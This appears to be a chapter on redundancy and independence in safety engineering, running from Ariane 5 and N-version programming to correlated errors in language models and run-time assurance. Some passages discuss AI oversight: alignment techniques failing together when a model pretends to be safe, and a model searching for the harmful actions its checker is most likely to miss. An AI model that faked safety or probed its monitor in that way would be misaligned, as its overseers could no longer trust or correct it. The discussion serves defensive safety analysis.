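A third channel of the same kind would reduce the chance of all three failing independently to about one in a billion, but the shared cause would still disable all three once in 20,000 demands. To do better, engineers have to remove the shared cause or add a safeguard that it does not affect.

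### Separation and diversity

Separation means safeguards do not share equipment, such as a computer or a power supply. Diversity means they work in different ways, like the two coils in Salem's trip breakers. Separation and diversity make independence more likely but do not guarantee it.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, launched in June 1996 with separation but not diversity, because its active and backup navigation units ran the same software. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the software included an alignment calculation from Ariane 4 that Ariane 5 did not need. Ariane 5 flew a different path, which produced a value too large for the old code to handle. The system treated any such error as a hardware failure, so it shut down the active unit. The backup had the same error and also shut down, and the rocket destroyed itself.

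Switching to a spare makes sense when a part has worn out, because the spare is probably still sound. On flight 501 the fault was in the program. Both units ran the same program on the same flight path, so once one had failed, the other was certain to fail too.

NASA's WIRE space telescope, launched in March 1999, had the opposite weakness. Its cover was supposed to open only after the spacecraft had given two commands, one to arm the explosive charges and one to fire them, but a single chip controlled both. When the chip powered up, it unexpectedly switched on all its outputs. The cover opened too soon and the telescope lost its coolant, which ended the mission on the first orbit.

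Wear usually affects separate parts at different times, so spare hardware works well. The NASA-led study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the same does not automatically hold for software, whose faults come from its design. Programs written by different people might still fail independently if they make different mistakes.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

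N-version programming relies on the possibility that separately written programs will fail independently. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, engineers had used two-version software in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, each version had to pass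 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed. The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

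But they failed together far too often to be independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected under independence. In the table below, the expected number for three or more programs is calculated from the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs expected if independent |
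|---|---|---|
| two or more | 1,255 | about 127 |
| three or more | 704 | fewer than 1 |

On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

One pair of programs shows how strong the dependence could be. A Virginia student's program failed on 323 of the million inputs. An Irvine student's program failed on 936, or about one in 1,000, including all 323 on which the Virginia program failed.

### Why separate programmers made the same mistakes

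About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

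Even different mistakes could cause programs to fail together. Knight and Leveson later reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them.

Some inputs, in other words, are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and two programs each fail on 10% of the hard demands and never on the others. Each program fails with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Suppose also that on any particular hard demand, the failure of one program makes the other no more likely to fail. They still fail together with a probability of:

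0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands

Suppose two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000 overall, but those failures all occur on hard demands, where each program independently fails one time in ten. When one program fails, the demand must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Both programs therefore fail together on one demand in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their overall failure rates.

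The general formula adds a term for this effect:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here pA and pB are the overall failure rates, and θA and θB are the chances that each program fails on a particular demand. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both programs. In the example it is 0.000099, almost all of the joint failure rate. If the demands that are hard for one program are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts. Engineers therefore try to design safeguards that tend to fail on different demands, for instance by having one measure temperature and the other pressure.

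### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that its small program, classroom programmers and loose development process did not represent the method as they taught it. They also cited a UCLA experiment that had produced six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed from those programs before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

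Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The published UCLA results included no test of independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a larger NASA experiment. It used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 simulated inputs, and the programs' failures were again not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team that reached this result.

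The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code do not represent a professional team building a flight-control system. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they tested. But none of the experiments had compared different processes, so they did not support the claim that a stricter process would have removed the shared faults.

Extra versions can still reduce failures, and neither experiment showed otherwise. In the 1986 data, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, while the average group of three that decided by majority failed on about 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

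Testing cannot establish whether two safeguards are independent in the most critical systems. US aviation regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to justify the assumption.

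### A second channel that may be perfect

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system uses about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software.

The argument in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) arose from the difficulty of assessing this pair. Littlewood and Rushby ask how likely the simple channel is to be imperfect, rather than how often it fails. By a perfect channel, they mean one with no design fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, though it may have harmless defects. They leave random hardware failures out of the calculation because engineers understand those better.

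Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since a perfect B would shut the reactor down.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
3. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or not, and this does not change from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore reveals nothing about B's perfection, and it is correct to multiply.

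The result is:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B has a dangerous fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The 1% is the assessors' degree of belief, rather than a failure rate, that B would fail on at least one possible demand, given the proofs, analysis and testing they have done.

The same argument does not work for two complex channels, because both would certainly have faults and a hard demand could expose faults in both at once.

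### What the bound assumes

In practice assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, assessors may suspect that the designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, and the same misunderstanding could have led to a fault in B. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term, C, for the chance of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

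For British civil nuclear systems, the lowest recommended claim for common-cause faults is 0.00001. If C has that value, the bound in the example is 0.00002, or one in 50,000. Reducing the chance that B is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would lower the bound only to 0.000011, because C would then account for nearly all of it.

The channels must also share almost nothing. Littlewood and Rushby mention an October 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. The aircraft's software had a poor method for rejecting false spikes in sensor data, and that part had no diverse backup. Two carefully designed channels would not help if both received the same bad data.

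Engineers have to estimate A's failure rate from tests that match real use. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands. The claim that B is perfect is more fragile, because a single dangerous fault found by testing or analysis disproves it. Engineers then have to replace the whole channel.

This bound covers only missed trips. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so adding B also adds a source of false trips, which need a separate calculation. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" B, whose chance of failure is nonzero but too small to matter in practice.

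A neural network could serve as channel A, because engineers can estimate its failure rate from tests, but it would be hard to justify as channel B, because nobody can yet make a credible case that a large network has no dangerous fault. The argument therefore supports pairing a learned controller with a short, verified monitor, as in the Simplex architecture, but not with a second learned controller.

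### Do language models make the same errors?

Language models from different companies may be less diverse than they seem, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

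Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

These figures measure how often two models make the same error when both are wrong. They do not show how often both are wrong on the same question, which also matters for independence. Some of the agreement may be harmless. If the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models will agree on the right one and the researchers will count a shared error, which could explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models.

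*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

When forecast errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen adds to every forecaster's error. The comparison between models and people is also approximate, because the figure for people comes from earlier research.

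How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models on difficult science questions, with each model answering every question five times. Among the pairings of answers in which at least one model was wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across four example pairs of models. Engineers therefore need to measure the particular pair they plan to use.

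### The 1986 experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for a program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs then ran a million inputs without a failure.

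At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The results for different agent systems were similar.

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Like the students in 1986, the agents had overlooked a special case in geometry.

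Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. This overstates the improvement over a typical program, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program because the other two outvote it. It did not help when two of the three had made the geometry mistake, and such groups failed on about 419 inputs.

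### Would AI safety techniques fail together?

AI developers often combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work if another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show why independence matters with an example of ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always failed in the same cases, using all ten would be no better than using one.

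They examined seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems, and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model gives some or all of the ratings.
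- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.

Dung and Mai judge that five conditions threaten all three: a model learns early in training to pretend to be safe; checking an answer to a task is not much easier than producing it; AI capability becomes extremely high or rises in sudden jumps; harmful behaviour spreads from narrow training to other areas; and the effects of training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

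They see more promise in combining two other techniques. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. It is uncertain, however, whether developers would accept the burden of using debate.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reason about possible failures rather than measuring them. Two techniques can share a condition on their list and still fail in different cases, and techniques with no shared condition might fail together for a reason not on the list. They also leave out monitoring of models in use, which they consider promising because it differs so much from training. Their analysis is a reason not to multiply these techniques' failure rates, but it does not provide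 the correct joint rate.

### One model checking another

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. The check's reliability depends on how often the checker misses the first model's errors, which can differ greatly from the checker's overall error rate.

Suppose a checker answers each multiple-choice question itself and approves the first model's answer if the two match. The checker is wrong on 10% of all questions, and each question has three wrong options. If its errors were independent and random, it would approve 0.1 × ⅓, or about 3%, of the first model's wrong answers. Suppose instead that the checker is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found. It would then approve 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the first model's wrong answers. That is nine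 times as many, although the checker's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company or family. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. The researchers recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model using questions with known answers.

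A more capable checker is therefore not always the better choice. If a strong checker misses 40% of the first model's errors because it tends to make the same ones, a weaker checker that misses 25% for unrelated reasons gives more protection, though it may also reject more correct answers.

People and models may complement each other better, since a model does not get tired and a person did not learn from the same training data. Radpour (2026) makes this case for laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, Radpour calculates that both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which Radpour does not measure. If the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, both miss 20%. Radpour also warns that errors become correlated when people accept a model's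 output without question.

A check can miss an error if it relies on whatever caused the error. Faulty equipment gave the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror the wrong shape. According to the Aerospace Corporation, quality inspectors relied on the same equipment and could not detect the mistake, even though independent checks had indicated a defect.

A second model that reviews a program may share the first model's misunderstanding of geometry, but running the program on cases with known answers can expose the error. A few lines of ordinary code can check a narrow limit, such as a maximum payment, and may be simple enough for Littlewood and Rushby's argument to apply. Many questions that developers give to a checking model, such as whether an email is misleading, have no simple test.

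These measurements all concern ordinary errors. As with the intruders in the Triton case, a model trying to get a harmful action approved could search for the actions its checker is most likely to miss. The checker's miss rate on those actions could be much higher than on a random sample of errors, so developers also need to test the checker against deliberate attempts to evade it.

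## Why engineers regard these methods as accepted

When engineers call a safety method "accepted", they may mean that it is in common use, that a published standard describes it, that a regulator recognises it as a way to comply with the law, or that there is evidence it works.

A method can meet one of these tests but fail another. Airbus was already using two-version software on the A310 when Knight and Leveson's experiment cast doubt on the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The F-16's ground-collision system has an unusually convincing record, yet Taiwan's air force was still waiting for it in 2026.

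### What regulators accept

US process-safety rules, which cover plants that handle dangerous chemicals, require employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The employer chooses which practices to follow. *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), guidance for OSHA's inspectors, lists possible sources of such practices: codes that states or cities have adopted, standards from broadly representative committees, less formal industry documents, and a company's own internal standards. None of these sources ranks above the others. For example, two standards for installing relief valves have similar but not identical requirements, and OSHA accepts either.

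The wording of the chosen standard affects how strictly OSHA enforces it. If an employer does not follow a provision that uses "shall", OSHA presumes a violation, though the employer may defend the decision. If the provision uses "should", OSHA does not presume a violation, and the inspector judges whether the employer's own approach is good practice.

A sound standard can also be wrong for a particular plant. Some refinery employers have used inspection practices meant for ammonia refrigeration vessels, which can leave hazards poorly controlled and lead to a citation. Combining individual clauses from several standards may cause the same problem, because committees write each standard's requirements to be used together.

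In Britain, employers must keep many risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They decide how far to go by comparing the cost and effort of a precaution with the risk it would remove. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the regulator can decide the great majority of cases by referring to existing good practice established through discussion with stakeholders.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has judged to satisfy the law when an employer applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE treats these standards as a minimum, and an employer who prefers a different method must show that the risk is no greater. Where one event could harm many people and the standard does not fully cover the situation, the employer may have to do more. For example, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*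 says that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

HSE prefers to recognise practices that remove a hazard or control it physically at its source over those that rely on procedures or protective clothing. This preference favours interlocks. Where an accident could have severe consequences, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about the probability of failure.

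Legal acceptance therefore rests mainly on informed agreement, and an employer can comply without a measured failure rate. Agreement can also go out of date. Galassi notes that OSHA has sometimes found provisions in published guidance that no longer reflected good practice.

### The argument from maturity

The main argument for trusting established safeguards is that they are mature. Engineers have used them for a long time and have learned from their failures. The safeguards are also simple enough to analyse fully, and they enforce limits on physical quantities such as pressure or distance. Some of these four reasons are stronger than others.

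A safeguard can be in service for many years and still provide little evidence that it works, because it has to act only when something goes wrong. US reactors have recently averaged roughly one automatic trip every two years. At that rate, one reactor's trip system would have to act about 15 times in 30 years. If it works every time, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 18% of the occasions when it is needed. A hundred such reactors would have 1,500 of these occasions, and a perfect record across all of them would lower that figure to 0.2%. But combining the records makes sense only if the systems and their conditions are similar.

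A development method with a long run of successes has the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, treat each product of a method as an independent trial. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product succeeds after n successes out of n is:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the estimated probability that the next product succeeds is 21/22, which leaves about a 5% chance that it falls short. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar one software project is to another.

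Investigating failures has clearly improved some safeguards. After Salem, for example, the NRC required a second way of opening the trip breakers. But the lessons do not reach every plant. At Salem, both breakers failed after three official warnings about closely related problems. When a standards body tightens a standard without making the change retroactive, US process-safety rules do not require existing plants to meet the new version, although employers must still show that their equipment is safe. HSE expects British plants to upgrade if that is reasonably practicable.

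Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Investigators can't learn from failures that haven't happened yet, and a repair may introduce a new fault.

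Some safeguards are simple, such as a gate switch, whose few parts an engineer can examine one by one. Sizewell B's primary protection system, with its 100,000 lines of code, is much more complex, and so is an autonomous unit that decides whether to destroy a rocket. Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing software with hardware may not make a function easier to check if it is equally complex in either form. They recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems, where analysts can concentrate on dangerous failures instead of every possible error.

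Even a complete analysis applies to a description of the device. On paper, Salem's breakers opened whenever the current stopped, but worn latches jammed.

Physical limits are the best reason for confidence, because many physical systems respond smoothly to stress. If a steel vessel holds at one and a half times its working pressure, engineers have good reason to expect it to hold at its working pressure. They cannot assume this of software, since a program that stores a number in 16 bits may handle 32,767 correctly and fail at 32,768. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software fails on specific combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too great. Engineers therefore cannot create a safety margin for software by testing it under heavier stress, as they can for a vessel.

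A physical limit can be precise and still be wrong. NEAR's acceleration limit and the first Kairos rocket's permitted speed range both caused false trips.

### How run-time assurance became a standard

ASTM approved the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, in 2017 and a revision in July 2021. The revision allows manufacturers to upgrade the unverified main function after the aircraft's initial certification, with minimal further changes to the approval.

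The standard divides the safeguard into four parts: the monitor, the switch, the backup and the input manager. The input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use it. For example, it can reject a compass reading above 360 degrees, or detect that two sensors disagree in a way the aircraft's motion cannot explain.

| Part | Main requirements | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
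| Input manager | check unverified data for invalid values, and check all data for consistency | the valid ranges and the model of consistent behaviour |
| Monitor | evaluate behaviour continuously, detect signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state, and select one source of commands | what to measure and where to set the threshold |
| Switch | obey only the monitor and pass on commands from exactly one source | how to change over without a harmful jolt |
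| Backup | use only checked data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its outer boundary | the recovery manoeuvre |

The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery and make sure the system detects failures in its own parts.

Another requirement is to calculate the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which it can protect the aircraft:

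coverage = conditions the monitor can judge ∩ conditions the backup can handle

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two sets. Suppose a drone's monitor works at heights up to 120 metres, and its backup needs at least 30 metres to recover. The coverage is then 30 to 120 metres, and the designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system outside that range.

ASTM recommends but does not require some measures that matter a great deal in practice, including setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching between controllers. None of its requirements gives a figure for how often the monitor may miss a danger or how reliable the backup must be. A safety assessment of the particular aircraft determines the required level of assurance. Two manufacturers' systems could therefore both comply but differ widely in reliability.

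To comply, a manufacturer turns the standard's general provisions into specific requirements for its own aircraft and verifies that the design meets them. In the 2021 edition of this run-time assurance standard, ASTM noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such complex functions. It expected the standard to provide a way to accept them.

### How much testing a reliability claim needs

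An engineer can follow an accepted standard without knowing how often the resulting safeguard will fail. If the safeguard acts on demand, the direct way to find out is to test it repeatedly.

If a safeguard works with probability R, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a safeguard with exactly that reliability would pass every trial no more than 5% of the time:

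0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure for the figure that US launch rules set for some flight termination systems. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740. Each further nine in the reliability figure multiplies the work by about ten:

| Reliability claimed with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
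| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

The trials must also resemble real emergencies. Firing Starship's detonators 2,995 times on a test bench would not have shown that the charges were too weak to break up the vehicle promptly.

Some equipment has to meet much higher targets. Civil aviation allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that makes this strict limit look reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

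Nobody can test for such a rate directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

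Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a period without failures should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no earlier evidence about the system, the chance that it runs for a further time t after running for time t₀ without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have 50% confidence in a billion more. A shorter test could be enough only if the observer already had strong reasons to expect such reliability.

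Finding and fixing bugs during the test does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the falling failure rate of one experimental program as its programmers removed bugs. According to the curve, the program would meet the aviation target once the programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive few inputs are easier to test. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to support the same target, while one that receives a single input a month needs 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. Shutdown systems benefit because engineers can simulate thousands of rare emergencies without waiting for them to occur. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone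 must determine whether every output was correct.

Advances in computing have since made large simulations much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that this has shifted the limits, but point out that confidence then depends on whether the simulator and the program that judges the outputs are trustworthy. They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. A protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system is a different case from a national air traffic control network.

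Designers can also avoid needing such high figures. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate, additional safeguards.

### Do stricter standards produce safer software?

Because testing cannot establish the highest reliability figures, many software standards instead prescribe how developers should work. They group their recommendations into levels and recommend more rigorous methods where a failure would do more harm. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) examines how much evidence there is that risk varies with these levels, and questions some of the assumptions behind them.

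Ten years later, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improved the chances of success. Users of IEC 61508 disagreed about what following the practices for a given safety integrity level showed about the finished system. No one was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

Standards committees have long known that it is hard to show software is very reliable. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC recommends statistical testing in its standard but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. The 1985 avionics software standard set no numerical limit on software errors because its committee did not trust the available methods of estimating them. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini objected that the industry required a very low failure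 probability but certified software by a method that could not show it.

Some engineers think it makes no sense to assign probabilities to design faults and want better working practices instead. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, the avionics standard was right not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this disagreement is itself about probability, because it concerns which practices make accidents less frequent.

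McDermid considers the alternative of judging software by evidence about the finished product instead of the process that produced it. This does not fully solve the problem for British law. To show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a company needs some idea of how much each extra precaution would reduce it, and McDermid finds fundamental difficulties in showing this for software under either approach.

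### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, argues that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even when each part does what its designers specified. This criticism would apply even if engineers could measure every part's reliability perfectly.

NEAR's fuel loss was partly caused by the interaction of two time limits in its software. The limits were so close together that short delays triggered a protection rule, which switched control away from a computer that was working normally. Testing either limit alone might not have revealed the problem.

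A probability of failure on demand does not capture this danger, because it measures only how often a safeguard fails to perform its specified function. If the specification is wrong, thousands of successful trials show only that the safeguard reliably does the wrong thing. Analysts have to study the safeguard together with the machine, its other safeguards and the people who operate it.

Component reliability still matters, since a jammed breaker can cause an accident, but Leveson's point limits what a record of reliable components can establish. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that many accidents in complex systems without software appeared to result from the design of the physical system or its operating procedures, while conventional reliability calculations left out design faults.

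### Combining analysis with experience

Engineers can answer part of the objection about measurement because they do not rely on testing alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the aircraft got through tests without crashing. A test of how a propeller withstands a bird strike is one step among many.

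In a safety case, engineers set out step by step why they believe a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting, and give evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. At its best, a safety case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge, but it can also become what critics call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

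Design analysis and testing can reinforce each other. Suppose analysis convinces assessors that there is a 90% chance that a safeguard has no dangerous design fault. If it does have one, suppose it fails on 1% of demands. A faulty safeguard would pass 300 realistic trials with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 successes, the chance that the safeguard is faulty falls from 10% to:

(0.1 × 0.049) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049) = about 0.5%

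The combined evidence is much stronger than the trials alone if the assessors had good grounds for the original 90%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that in practice such combinations usually give only a modest improvement, not enough to support the most extreme claims.

The calculation also assumes that the trials included the situations in which a fault would appear. If the fault appears only in icy weather and all 300 trials took place in summer, the chance of a fault is still 10%. A service record has the same limitation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. For example, the alignment software that caused Ariane 5's first flight to fail had come from Ariane 4, which flew a different path.

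A safeguard can miss a larger share of dangers when a machine moves to a new place, even if every part works as well as before. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that is physically the same in a factory and in a retirement home but presents different hazards in each. Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of ordinary dangers and 30% of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 1% of all dangers, the safeguard misses about 1.3% overall. If the machine moves to a place where the unusual kind makes up 20%, the safeguard misses 6.8%, about five times the earlier rate.

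Upgrading the main controller can have a similar effect, even when F3269 allows the upgrade. If the proof covers every state from which the backup might have to take over, it still holds for the new controller. But the service record may no longer apply, because the new controller may need the backup more often or in different situations. For example, if the backup fails once in 1,000 takeovers, an upgrade that raises the number of takeovers from one a year to ten cuts the expected interval between failures from 1,000 years to 100.

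## Learned controllers and learned perception in physical machines

The gate switch on a robot's fence cuts power to the arm when the gate opens, whether the arm is controlled by a hand-written program or a neural network trained on examples. The switch responds only to the gate's position, so the engineer who fits it does not need to know how the controller works. The main argument for using established safeguards with learned systems is that engineers can build a sound safeguard without understanding the system it guards.

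The argument depends on four premises about the particular machine:

1. Engineers can state the limit, and measure whether the machine is within it, without relying on the learned part.
2. The safeguard fails independently of the learned part.
3. The machine can reach a safe state in time.
4. The learned part does not act against the safeguard.

All four hold for the arm. A switch can detect an open gate, it shares no computer with the network, the arm stops before a worker can reach it, and the network cannot tamper with the switch. A driverless car is a harder case because it may need a neural network to detect pedestrians.

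### Who relies on the argument and who qualifies it

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a slide deck from the aircraft-electronics maker Collins Aerospace, explains why aircraft that use neural networks need run-time assurance. Developers of avionics software must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, partly by tracing its code back to those requirements. A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, which nobody can trace to a requirement. Cofer accepts that the network may behave unexpectedly and relies on run-time assurance to keep that behaviour from endangering the aircraft.

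Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, go further and treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. A research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also uses a Simplex architecture as the layer that keeps a machine safe in operation. But Cofer questions the whole approach because engineers may not always be able to find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

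*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes two limits on applying safety engineering to AI. Engineers cannot quantify a learned model's failures as they do those of control equipment, which makes it hard to decide how much risk to tolerate. Many of the techniques that give confidence in ordinary software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, also do not transfer to learned models, whose design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

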